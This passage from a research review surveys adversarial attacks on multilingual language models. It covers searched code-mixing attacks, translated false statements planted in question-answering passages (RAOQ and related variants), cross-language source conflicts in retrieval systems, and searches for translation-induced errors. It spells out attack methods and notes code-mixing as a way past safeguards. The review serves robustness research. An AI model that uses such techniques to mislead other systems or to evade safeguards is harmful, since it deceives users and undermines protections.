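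The defence looks much weaker when Bumblebee searches for new sentences. It had chosen the old ones for their effect on the original encoder, and some of them would probably have failed against any other encoder. A new search using all the XNLI languages reduced the newly trained encoder's accuracy to 12.63%. Reusing the old sentences would have made the defence look about four times as good.

Training helped more when attackers used fewer languages. Under a fresh Swahili-only attack, accuracy rose from 38.54% for the English-only encoder to 58.58%. With Filipino, which was not among the training languages, it rose from 36.96% to 49.14%. The Filipino result suggests that the encoder learned something more general than familiar foreign phrases.

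### Foreign words in English, and English words elsewhere

The encoders in these experiments are now old, and most of the newer evidence on mixed-language text comes from LLMs. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight LLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading comprehension, exam questions and XNLI. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns in the English text with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. They also put English nouns into text in those four languages.

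All eight models did worse on English sentences with foreign nouns than on plain English, whichever language the nouns came from. Putting English nouns into sentences in other languages usually helped or made no difference. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B in Arabic, from 0.35 to 0.48, and the only decline was for Qwen 7B in Chinese, from 0.56 to 0.55.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B help explain the pattern:

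| Text | Arabic | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| English with nouns from this language | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| This language with English nouns | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| This language only | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

For Arabic and Chinese, the model's scores on both kinds of mixture fall between its scores on the two unmixed versions. The model is better at English, so it scores higher when more of the input is in English. This would happen even if mixing languages did not itself lower the scores.

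The German and French results suggest that switching languages within a sentence does lower scores slightly. English text with French nouns scored 0.67, compared with 0.68 for text entirely in French. That difference could come from rounding, but Qwen 72B shows a larger one, scoring 0.65 on English with French nouns and 0.68 on French alone. For a model that reads French nearly as well as English, mixed text seems to be harder than text in either language.

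Replacing about 20% of words at random did no more damage overall than swaps that respected grammar, contrary to what Mohamed and colleagues expected. Llama 70B scored slightly higher with random swaps (0.67–0.68) than with the grammatical noun swaps, perhaps because nouns carry more of the information needed for an answer.

All these losses are small compared with the effect of changing the prompt. When Mohamed and colleagues told the models that the text mixed English with another language, Llama 70B fell to 0.50 on English with Chinese nouns, while Qwen 72B rose to 0.72. Qwen scored lower on plain English, but that test had no extra instruction, so some of the gain may come from the prompt's wording. They also trained Llama 8B to write mixed-language text, which raised its accuracy on English with foreign nouns by 0.03–0.04.

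### Mixed-language questions in 2026

Multiple-choice tests can hide misunderstandings, because a model may recognise the right option without following every word of the question. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) used difficult factual questions without answer options in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite English questions as mixtures of English and twelve other languages, four of them in both their own script and Latin letters.

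Eleven models scored on average about 11% lower than they did on the English originals. GPT-4.1's score fell from 40.10 to 36.83, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 28.30 to 22.23.

Some of these losses come from faulty questions. Native speakers rated from 1 to 5 how well each mixed question kept its meaning. For Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia with little text online, the average rating was below 3 for every way of mixing, and GPT-4.1 lost 6.5 points. But GPT-4.1 also lost 4 points in Korean, where the ratings were almost perfect, and less than 2 points in Indonesian, where they were also high.

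The models did slightly better when the mixed question followed English grammar than when it followed the other language's grammar, with average scores of 14.94 and 14.42. People rated the questions with English grammar as less natural, at 2.99 compared with 3.88. Tan and Joty's attacks and half of the experiments in *Lost in the Mix* use English grammar with foreign insertions, so they test a kind of mixing that people find less natural and that may be slightly easier for models.

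Winata and colleagues compared the mixed questions only with English ones, so their results don't show whether English words help in a foreign sentence. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, added full translations of the questions in nine languages and tested ten models. These are the average F1 scores:

| Form of the question | Average F1 |
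|---|---|
| English | 14.8 |
| English grammar with foreign words | 11.3 |
| Foreign grammar with English words | 8.7 |
| Full translation | 6.7 |

The order matches the earlier finding. Seven of the ten models did better on foreign-grammar questions with English words than on full translations, and the three exceptions were all Qwen models. The amount of English probably explains part of the difference between the two mixed forms, since English made up about 59% of the tokens in the first and 40% in the second.

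The scoring may exaggerate the drop. Park and colleagues counted how many words each answer shared with a single reference answer. A correct Korean answer to a Korean question would share few words with an English reference. This would lower the scores for translated questions most and could make English words look more helpful than they are.

Park and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states for each mixed question with those for its English and fully translated versions. The hidden states stayed closer to the English version when the question had English grammar, and moved towards the translation when it had foreign grammar. The further they moved from the English version, the more the score tended to fall, with a correlation of about 0.49. When the researchers pushed the hidden states for the foreign words towards those for the English words in the same question, the models answered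 better. This is evidence that the movement away from English contributes to the errors.

The newest models lose very little performance on a simpler task. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could classify sentences from Romanian news sites as satirical or factual. It then inserted English, German, French or Italian into the sentences in four ways, from replacing half the words at random to replacing complete grammatical units.

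| Model | Romanian only (macro-F1) | Mixed (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 |

Gemma 3 27B seems to have treated foreign words as a sign of satire. It labeled 76.3% of the factual sentences satirical when they were in Romanian, and 97.9% after random word replacement. Random replacement lowered scores the most, by 9 points on average. Replacing complete grammatical units usually lowered scores by less than 3 points, and it did not lower GPT-6 Luna's scores.

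Smădu and colleagues also had experts review 715 of the mixed sentences and kept only 391. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on these, but there is no score for the same sentences in Romanian alone, so we can't tell how much the mixing affected its score. The high rejection rate is a reason to be cautious about the other results, because most tests of this kind use machine-made mixtures that no person has checked.

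### Searching for failures in current models

These LLM studies measured average losses and did not search for the most harmful mixture, so their results are comparable with the random column in Tan and Joty's table. No published study appears to have repeated the search-based attack on a current LLM. *AdvCodeMix* (2021) describes another targeted attack, which finds and alters the most important words in text that is already code-mixed, but it was tested on the classifiers of that time. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, discuss deliberate mixing mainly as a way to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards.

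We can't infer from recent models' small average losses how they would do against a search for mixed-language sentences that cause errors. XLM-R large lost about five points when languages were mixed at random and more than seventy when the mixtures were chosen by search. GPT-6 Luna's loss of 1.1 points is an average over many sentences. Most of them may have no effect while a few change the answer, and a search needs to find only one of those few.

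It is also unclear whether current LLMs still rely on shared words. In *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a survey of 327 studies, Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report that models rely on shallow word cues in mixed-language question answering and inference, but the studies they cite as evidence are from 2018 to 2021. Abdaljalil and colleagues ran the closest LLM counterpart to Tan and Joty's two-language test, but most of their models did the task too poorly to settle the question.

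Repeating the attack would be fairly easy with an open model, which gives the probability of each answer. Tan and Joty's search through all 5,010 XNLI test items took 60 to 90 minutes on eight graphics processors, and a larger model would take longer. Bilingual readers would then need to label the mixed-language sentences that the search found, so that a model isn't marked wrong when the mixing changed a sentence's meaning.

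## Translated false statements inserted into question-answering passages

An attacker can also insert a misleading sentence into a text without changing the existing wording, whereas Tan and Joty's code-mixed attacks reword the text. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, tried this on mBERT with MLQA, a question-answering dataset in English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. The model is given a question and a passage and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. The same items exist in several languages, so a German question can be paired with a Spanish passage. Unlike XNLI, MLQA therefore requires a model to match texts across languages.

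mBERT had learned the task from about 87,000 English questions in a dataset called SQuAD. The F1 scores below measure how closely the words of its answers match those of the correct answers. Except where the text is all in English, they are averages over the 49 combinations of question and passage language.

### Turning a question into a false statement

To create the attack, a program finds the question word in an English question and applies one of eight rules to turn the question into a statement with a gap for the answer. For example, "When did Destiny's Child release their second album?" becomes "Destiny's Child released their second album in ...". The program fills the gap with a random date or number, or with a random name of the same type as the answer the model originally gave. A machine translation system then translates the statement into the other six languages, and the program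 inserts one version at a random position in the passage.

The four variants differ in whether the statement contains a false answer and whether it keeps the question's names and key words. The fillers in these examples are invented.

| Variant | False answer? | Question's key words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAOQ (random answer, original question) | Yes | All kept | Destiny's Child released their second album in 1974. |
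| RARQ (random answer, random question) | Yes | One replaced | The Beach Boys released their second album in 1974. |
| NAOQ (no answer, original question) | No | All kept | Destiny's Child released their second album in. |
| NARQ (no answer, random question) | No | One replaced | The Beach Boys released their second album in. |

In one published item, a German question asks for an example of a programming language used to write macros. The Spanish passage names BeanShell, Jython and JavaScript. After the program inserted the English sentence "RCA Records is an example of a TBD used to write macros", mBERT answered "RCA Records".

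Unlike Tan and Joty's search, this program makes only one statement of each kind per question, so its scores measure the average effect of the attack rather than the worst case.

### The language of the inserted statement

Without an attack, mBERT's average F1 was 52.1. Rosenthal and colleagues then inserted statements in five ways:

| Variant | Passage's language | Question's language | English | German | Chinese |
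|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAOQ | 24.8 | 7.5 | 17.2 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| RARQ | 36.3 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 33.1 | 37.8 |
| NAOQ | 39.5 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| NARQ | 41.0 | 24.8 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.5 |

RAOQ, the strongest variant, gives the model a true answer and a false one. A model that chose between them at random would score about 26, half its original score. mBERT scored close to this when the false statement was in the passage's language. When the statement was in the question's language, mBERT scored 7.5, so it must have chosen the false answer most of the time. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that mBERT prioritizes the question's language and English.

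mBERT's preference for the question's language may come from relying on lexical overlap, as Tan and Joty suspected of their encoders. The program builds the statement from the question, so a statement in the same language repeats much of the question's wording. In 42 of the 49 combinations, the true answer is in a passage in another language and shares few words with the question. The no-answer variants fit this explanation, since they halve the score without offering a false answer to copy. The study did not test paraphrased statements that are in the question's language but share few words with the question, which would help separate the effect of language from that of word overlap.

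The evidence that the models prefer English is clearer. English, German and Chinese statements each match the question's language in one seventh of the combinations, so word matching should help all three about equally. RAOQ statements still did more harm in English than in German (by 6 points) or Chinese (by 12). Part of the difference could come from translation errors that weakened the German and Chinese statements, since the English ones are the originals.

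### The same attack in English alone

In a monolingual control, the question, passage and statement were all in English. RAOQ lowered mBERT's F1 on MLQA from 80.4 to 11.8, a loss of 85%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall from 52.1 to 7.5 across all language combinations. The attack therefore works without mixing languages, although the choice of language affects how well it works.

BERT, the English-only counterpart of mBERT, fell from 69.2 to 29.2 on the same data. On SQuAD it fell from 86.0 to 39.3, while mBERT fell from 89.0 to 13.0. Rosenthal and colleagues take this as evidence that the multilingual model is easier to attack. That was clearly true under RAOQ, but under RARQ the two models scored almost the same on MLQA, at 37.3 for BERT and 37.9 for mBERT. The comparison also involves only one model of each kind, and BERT was 11 points worse on the unaltered MLQA questions,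 so we can't tell whether training on many languages caused the difference.

### Whether two answers make the test unfair

In a small check by Rosenthal and colleagues, two native speakers read 100 English passages and looked for a sentence that did not belong. They spotted the RAOQ statement in 19 of 20 cases. One of these statements credits a library mural to "The National Declassification Center artist", while the passage names the artist as Millard Sheets. The check addresses a concern about fairness. A reader who knows nothing about Destiny's Child may be unable to tell which of two release dates is right, so it can seem unfair to count the false one as an error.

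This shows that people can usually find the false statement when they are looking for one. mBERT had a different task, and its training passages contained no planted answers, so it was not trained to treat any sentence as possibly false. The check with people covered only 20 cases, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 75%. It also did not include translated statements.

The RARQ results are better evidence against the objection. RARQ statements are about something other than what the question asks, so the passage still has only one right answer, yet F1 fell to 15.7 when they were in the question's language. An unfair choice between two answers can't explain that drop, or the damage from statements that contain no answer.

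### Training on translated questions

The team also trained mBERT on SQuAD questions and passages that they had machine-translated into the other six languages. One of their main findings is that translated data helps build a more robust system. This training raised the score without an attack from 52.1 to 58.3, but its effect under attack is harder to establish because two tables in the paper label the same scores differently.

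The columns in the main results seem to be out of order. They give 9.3 for Chinese RAOQ statements, but the table of defence results gives 9.3 for statements in the question's language and 9.2 for English ones. The other three variants show the same mismatch. As printed, the drop from 29.5 for the model trained only on English to 9.3 would mean that training on Chinese made Chinese statements far more harmful. The last column below shows the RAOQ scores with the order corrected. Its German and Chinese entries are inferred, since the defence table leaves those languages out.

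| Language of the statement | Trained on English | Trained on translations, main results | Trained on translations, corrected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage's | 24.8 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Question's | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| English | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| German | 23.2 | 28.1 | 16.1 |
| Chinese | 29.5 | 9.3 | 28.1 |

The corrected order is more plausible because Chinese statements remain the least harmful, as they were for the model trained on English. With either labelling, training on translated data alone gave little or no protection. It raised the model's score without inserted statements by about six points, but lowered its score when the statements were in English or the passage's language, and raised it by less than two points when they were in the question's language.

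### Training on false statements

In separate experiments, Rosenthal and colleagues added false statements to the training passages to teach the model to ignore them. The table's last column gives the range of scores for RAOQ statements in English, the question's language and the passage's language.

| Training data | No attack | Under RAOQ |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.1 | 7.5–24.8 |
| English, with RAOQ statements | 48.8 | 32.9–38.0 |
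| Translations | 58.3 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Translations, with RAOQ statements | 58.0 | 54.1–56.9 |
| Translations, with RARQ statements | 57.9 | 47.2–52.1 |
| Translations, with NAOQ statements | 58.0 | 29.5–38.0 |

Translated training data helped when combined with RAOQ statements. The model trained on both lost at most four points under attack, and its ordinary score hardly changed. The false statements in its training data were in all seven languages, whereas those for the model trained on English were only in English, so the improvement may come from either the translated questions or the translated statements.

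Training on RARQ also protected the model well against RAOQ, which it had not been trained on. But the same rules produce all four variants, and the model may have learned to recognise their form. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a study of conflicting Chinese and English evidence, describes a similar problem with its original benchmark. A simple rule-based program solved the benchmark perfectly, but its score collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed answer templates. A fairer test of the MLQA defence would use false statements written by people.

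### LLMs answering from several documents

More recent work mostly studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and puts them into an LLM's prompt with the question. Language can affect the answer as early as the search step. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, found that search systems generally favour documents in the question's language and in English.

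LLMs show similar preferences when they choose a document to cite. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open models an English question, several relevant English documents and a sentence that one of the documents supported. They then translated only that document. Llama 3.3 70B cited it correctly 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. When they asked the questions in eight other languages, accuracy was usually highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the rest were in English. The models also sometimes cited an irrelevant English document over a relevant one in another language.

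The effect is much smaller when the other documents merely fail to answer the question. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) gave four LLMs one useful passage in a language other than the question's, then added three unhelpful passages. This lowered accuracy on open questions by 9 to 24 points. Changing whether the unhelpful passages were in the question's language or another one changed the result by at most 4.2 points.

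Some of the models' apparent preference for passages in the question's language comes from writing the answer rather than reading the passages. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that models answer non-English questions better from a passage in the question's language than from an equivalent English passage. But when Qi and colleagues asked models for only the letter of a multiple-choice option, the passage's language changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

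### When the documents disagree

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the MLQA attack. It gave eight LLMs two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The non-English article contained a recent fact missing from the English one. In a second version, another LLM added a conflicting account of that fact to the English article. The researchers kept only questions that the model couldn't answer without the articles.

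The table shows how often GPT-5.5 gave the fact from the non-English article.

| Non-English article | English article lacks the fact: asked in the article's language (%) | Asked in English (%) | English article contradicts it: asked in the article's language (%) | Asked in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100.0 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 99.3 | 99.3 | 87.5 | 23.9 |
| Japanese | 98.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 25.0 |
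| Korean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 17.0 |
| Bengali | 95.6 | 99.3 | 88.5 | 19.8 |

GPT-5.5 could almost always find a fact in another language, but when the articles disagreed, it usually gave the answer from the article in the question's language. Across the eight models, the average difference between the two question languages was 55.7 points. This gap stayed large when the researchers swapped the two accounts between the articles, and nearly disappeared when both articles gave the same fact.

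These controls make it unlikely that the altered sentences or poor reading of one language caused the result. Word matching is harder to rule out. In three smaller models, the researchers found no consistent link between the preference and how similar the question's vector was to each article's, but comparing whole articles could easily miss a match with the one sentence that matters.

GPT-5.5 showed no sign of favouring English. When the articles disagreed, it cited the one in the question's language for 89.9% of non-English questions and 80.3% of English ones.

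In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 LLMs on collections of news articles in two languages. They inserted two conflicting sentences, one in each language, that named different people as, for example, a band's original singer. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the model's answer changed. Models tended to ignore information in Russian, and several favoured the language of the question. Models favoured English over German and Turkish in collections of about 1,000 words, but not in those of about 25,000 words, where they favoured Chinese most.

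Östling and Kurfalı's claim that language decided the answer in less than 10% of cases seems to rest on a counting error. In the highest case, GPT-5 mini with English and Russian, they compare 97 language-driven choices with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten language pairs. Their design gives each pair 24 swaps in five question languages, or 120 comparisons, so language decided 81% of them. Other models and language pairs had lower shares.

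Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from a false source. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, gave six LLMs a true source and a false one in different languages. On factual questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly from memory in both languages, its accuracy was 79.5% when the question was in the true source's language and 37.6% when it was in the false source's language.

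Training can also reduce the preference in LLMs. Ki, Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to give the non-English article's fact when asked in English. On test items chosen because the models had shown the preference, the training cut the difference between question languages from about 60 points to less than 5. As in the MLQA defence, the researchers had decided in advance which account was right, but someone running a real search system usually doesn't know that.

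### Whether the models report the conflict

When two sources disagree and nothing shows which is right, the most useful answer would mention both. These tests made that difficult because Ki, Zhang and colleagues asked for a single sentence citing the most relevant document, and Östling and Kurfalı asked for only a person's name. Choosing the source in the question's language is a defensible way to break a tie, since people often prefer search results in their own language, as *MLAIRE* points out, but the user then doesn't learn that another account exists.

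With the longer collections, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in 2,385 of 2,400 trials. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction to answer with only a name, models mentioned the conflict more often but still missed it in a large majority of cases. The results were similar when all the articles were in one language, so this failure doesn't come from working across languages. The failure may depend on how the models were asked. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest effort setting for reasoning models, and they cite earlier work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

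## Automatic searches for text that fails after translation

Tan and Joty searched for foreign phrases that would mislead a model, while other teams have searched for texts that cause errors after machine translation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, looked for questions that LLMs answer correctly in English but not in another language. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, looked for altered English reviews that fool a classifier both before and after round-trip translation (into another language and back). Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, looked for English sentences that lose part of their meaning in round-trip translation by the strongest LLMs.

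| Search | What it rewarded | Models it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A right answer in English and a wrong one in the target language | LLMs from 2024 |
| Bhandari and Chen | A wrong label that survives a round trip | BERT, an English encoder |
| Burkert and colleagues | Lost meaning after a round trip, in several languages | Frontier LLMs of 2026 |

### Adding hints towards a wrong answer

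Xu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from five English collections, including MMLU's exam questions. GPT-4o translated each question with its options and answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence or two hinting at a wrong option without saying anything false, and Google Translate translated this hint into the target language.

One question asks which tissue consists of long protein strands that contract and relax. The added sentences discuss connective tissue and the tendons that join muscles to bones. Llama 3.1 70B answered "muscle" in English and "ligaments" in German.

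To find hints that work, five LLMs answered both versions of each question, and a program scored the pair:

V = E² − T

E is the share of the five models that answered correctly in English, and T is the share that did so in the target language. A pair had to reach a threshold of 0.8 to enter the collection. If one model fails in English, E² is 0.64, so all five must be right in English. At most one can be right in the target language.

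Pairs that fell short went into a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step. The program kept the twelve highest-scoring pairs, added further hints to them and scored them again. It did this for up to four rounds, or six if some pair had already reached 0.6. It stopped working on a question once it had found three successful pairs.

The search produced 6,713 pairs in 16 languages, from 242 in Spanish to 813 in Yoruba. Finding a pair cost less than five cents in most languages. It cost more in French, Spanish, Italian and German because failures were rarer in those languages.

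Xu and colleagues then tested ten LLMs, including the five used in the search, on the collection. All ten scored close to 100% in English, and most scored on average more than 50 points lower in the other languages. The table gives some of the results, including one from a second search in which GPT-4o replaced two of the five models.

| Model | Used in the search? | Result on the translated questions |
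|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 11% correct in Chinese, 22% in French |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 28% correct in Chinese, 32% in French |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Drop of more than 20 points in most languages |
| GPT-4o | No | Drop of about 30 points in Chinese |
| GPT-4o | Yes, in the second search | Drop of 58 points in Chinese |

GPT-4o's drop nearly doubled although the model was the same, while the two models it replaced did slightly better than before. Like the gap between random and searched mixing in Tan and Joty's tests, these results show how much a model's score depends on whether the search targeted it.

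### Why a collection of failures can't show how common failure is

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 880 in Chinese, so the true gap is two percentage points. It might get 60 right only in English and 40 right only in Chinese. A test made from the 60 would show 100% accuracy in English and 0% in Chinese, while a test made from the 40 would show the opposite.

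The near-perfect English scores in *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* therefore result mostly from the entry rule, as does much of the gap. Results from models outside the search are better evidence, because the program didn't use those models' answers to select questions. But these models resemble the ones in the search and probably share many of their weaknesses. Xu and colleagues did not search for questions that models answer correctly in Chinese but miss in English. Such a search would show how much of the gap comes from the language and how much from questions that models answer unreliably in any language.

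They did compare their search with simpler methods, by measuring how often English questions yielded pairs that met their standard:

| Method | Chinese (%) | Japanese (%) | French (%) | German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Background sentences added once, without a search | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Full search | 43.1 | 59.4 | 13.2 | 32.3 |

Translation alone produced no qualifying pair in any of the four languages. This suggests that failures shared by nearly all the models are rare without added hints, at least in languages with plenty of training data. Translation may still have done some harm, since a question that only one or two of the models missed wouldn't qualify.

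Burkert and colleagues measured a selection effect directly in a separate part of *M-GATE*, in which models judge whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. Linguists wrote the sentences in 30 languages. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models misjudged it, and the researchers then kept the hardest of these. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

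Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the selected sentences and 0.94 on unselected sentences by the same linguists. GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 and 0.90. From the selected sentences alone, a reader might conclude that GPT-5.5 can barely recognise a grammatical error. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* gives no accuracy figures for a comparable unselected set, so we can't correct its results in the same way.

### Whether the translated questions are still the same questions

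As with Tan and Joty's attacks, a search for wrong answers tends to collect faulty translations. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having an LLM check that the initial translations kept the original meaning. They also had four computer science students review 100 pairs in each language.

The students judged an average of 91% of pairs to be equivalent in meaning, ranging from 83% for Amharic to 98% for Spanish. They judged that the correct answer stayed the same in an average of 95% of pairs, ranging from 88% to 100%. If they are right, faulty questions explain only a small part of a 50-point drop. Faulty questions could explain a much larger share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's smaller drop, because a strong model will get more of the sound questions right but still fail the faulty ones.

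The students were proficient in English and in "various translation tools", which is a weak qualification for judging Amharic or Zulu. Someone who checks a sentence with a translation tool can easily miss a phrase that no native speaker would use. Some published examples have this problem. One asks which day people call "hump day", an English nickname for Wednesday, and adds that many people look forward to Saturday. The Spanish version asks about the *día de la cima* ("day of the summit"), a literal translation that isn't a common Spanish name for any day. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly only in English.

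In another example, two sides of a debate are "just voicing an what?" The correct answer is "opinion", and one of the wrong options is "untrue". English grammar rules that option out, because people can't voice "an untrue". But in the Ukrainian version, the option is a noun meaning "a falsehood", which fits the sentence. OpenAI's o1-mini chose it and answered incorrectly.

In both cases the translation removed a clue. A Spanish or Ukrainian user would still see the model's error, but it is weak evidence of how well the model understands Spanish or Ukrainian. Xu and colleagues did not collect native speakers' scores on the translated questions, which would show how many questions lost a clue this way.

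### Related languages and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues also tested whether questions that cause errors in one language do so in others. They took 100 pairs from each language, translated them into the other fifteen languages, and tested six models. Questions found through Chinese, Japanese or Korean lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy substantially in the other two languages, but less in French, German and Spanish. Questions found through a European language lowered accuracy more in the other European languages.

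The researchers attribute this to linguistic relationships. That explanation fits Chinese, Japanese and Korean less well, because they belong to three different language families, although the researchers group them as one. The three languages do share many words, so a translator may create the same awkward or ambiguous term in all of them. The pattern could therefore come partly from the translated questions.

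They next fine-tuned four small models on either the Chinese or the French questions and measured accuracy in the other languages. These are the average gains in points from ordinary supervised training:

| Model | Trained on Chinese: gain in Japanese and Korean | Trained on Chinese: gain in French, German and Spanish | Trained on French: gain in German and Spanish | Trained on French: gain in Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
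|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | 32 | 41 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 24 | 30 | 24 |

Chinese training helped Japanese and Korean more than it helped the European languages. The corresponding advantage after French training was smaller and almost disappeared for Gemma.

The gains in unrelated languages are also large, which suggests that the models learned something that doesn't depend on the language. Every training item is a question with a hint towards a wrong answer, so the models may have learned to ignore such hints. They may also have learned some of the answers. The published examples include the same biology question in Chinese and Japanese, and the same medical question in French and Italian. Xu and colleagues do not report removing test questions that also appear in the training data in another language.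 If these overlaps are more common between related languages, they could explain part of the pattern in the table.

### Attacks that a round trip removes

*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* uses translation to expose a model's weakness, but translation can also hide one. Bhandari and Chen ran six standard attacks on a BERT classifier that labels English film reviews as positive or negative. These attacks find the words that most affect the label and change them until the label flips. Some substitute synonyms, while others insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with one that looks the same.

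Bhandari and Chen translated the successful attacks into Spanish, German and French and back into English. On average, over 66% of them stopped working after a round trip through at least one of the three languages. A defender who used only one language would stop fewer. Even for TextFooler, the attack that translation weakened most, about half of the examples still fooled BERT after a round trip through any single language.

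Translation removes these changes because many English wordings with the same meaning share a translation. Suppose an attacker changes "a boring film" to "a dull film", and BERT wrongly calls the second version positive. A German translator might write *langweilig* for either word, and *langweilig* is likely to become "boring" when translated back into English. A translator may also correct a misspelling that misled BERT, because the rest of the sentence makes the intended word clear.

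Another reason is that this kind of attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text close to the classifier's decision boundary. Almost any rewording might then restore the correct label. Comparing round-trip translation with a simple English paraphrase would show how much the foreign language contributes, but the study doesn't do this. It also doesn't report how often a round trip changes the label of an unaltered review. Bhandari and Chen call round-trip translation an effective defence that takes few resources, but without that figure we can't tell how much it would lower accuracy on ordinary reviews.

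### Putting the translator inside the search

The defence works much less well against an attacker who expects it. Bhandari and Chen added a translation step to three of the attacks. Each time the program tried a new word, it translated the sentence through the chosen languages and discarded the sentence if it no longer received the wrong label afterwards.

The modified attacks succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the originals. By design, their successes hold up in the languages used during the search. They also held up fairly well in a language that the search had not used:

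| Language left out of the search | TextFooler with translation (%) | Original TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| German | 74.1 | 52.0 |
| French | 67.0 | 50.8 |

The search therefore found some errors that don't depend on one exact wording or language. All three languages are Western European, though, and the team used only one family of translation systems. A defender who used a different translator, or translated through Japanese, might remove more of these attacks.

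The stronger attacks also change more of the text. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's share of altered words rose from 41% to 56%, and a standard measure of similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Some of the rewritten reviews may no longer express the same opinion, in which case BERT's new label would be correct. Bhandari and Chen checked similarity with automatic measures and did not ask people to label the results.

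### What frontier models lose on a round trip

By 2026, researchers had some difficulty finding sentences that the best models couldn't translate into another language and back without changing the meaning. Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS built the translation part of *M-GATE* from 100 English sentences. The tested model translates each sentence into one of 29 languages, then translates it back in a separate request without seeing the original. Three smaller LLMs compare the two English versions and rate how well the meaning is preserved on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first version of the test, four strong models all scored between 4.4 and 4.6, which made them hard to tell apart.

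The team therefore tried 133 harder candidates in six rounds. A frontier model translated each one through Czech, Polish, Finnish, Japanese, Chinese, Fijian and Kinyarwanda. People chose which kinds of difficulty to try, while the translation and scoring were automatic.

| Suspected difficulty | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine points such as the scope of a negation | 28 | Most survived |
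| Numbers, dates and complex sentence structure | 30 | Numbers and dates scored near the ceiling, some structures did not |
| Whole paragraphs | 20 | Little harder than single sentences |
| Words without an exact counterpart, such as kinship terms | 35 | Most survived |
| Two people of the same gender, with ambiguous pronouns | 15 | The most consistent losses |
| One person who does two things | 5 | Survived |

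Idioms, quantifier scope (what words like "every" apply to) and counterfactuals also scored near the ceiling. The main remaining problem was keeping track of who did what. For example, in "Maria complained to Anna about the delay, and she apologised", a reader infers that Anna apologised, but neither the grammar nor the pronoun's gender settles it. After a round trip, models tended to preserve the events but lose the person responsible. Burkert and colleagues illustrate this with "she dismissed his concerns", which came back as "the concerns were dismissed".

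This held for languages with much training data and for those with little. It also fits the Greek study, in which encoders did worst on pronouns and tense. However, the two results concern different failures. An encoder may fail to detect a changed pronoun, whereas an LLM may interpret the sentence correctly and still produce a translation that omits the person. Japanese often omits the subject when readers can infer it, so a natural Japanese translation could cause the person to be lost when the text is translated back.

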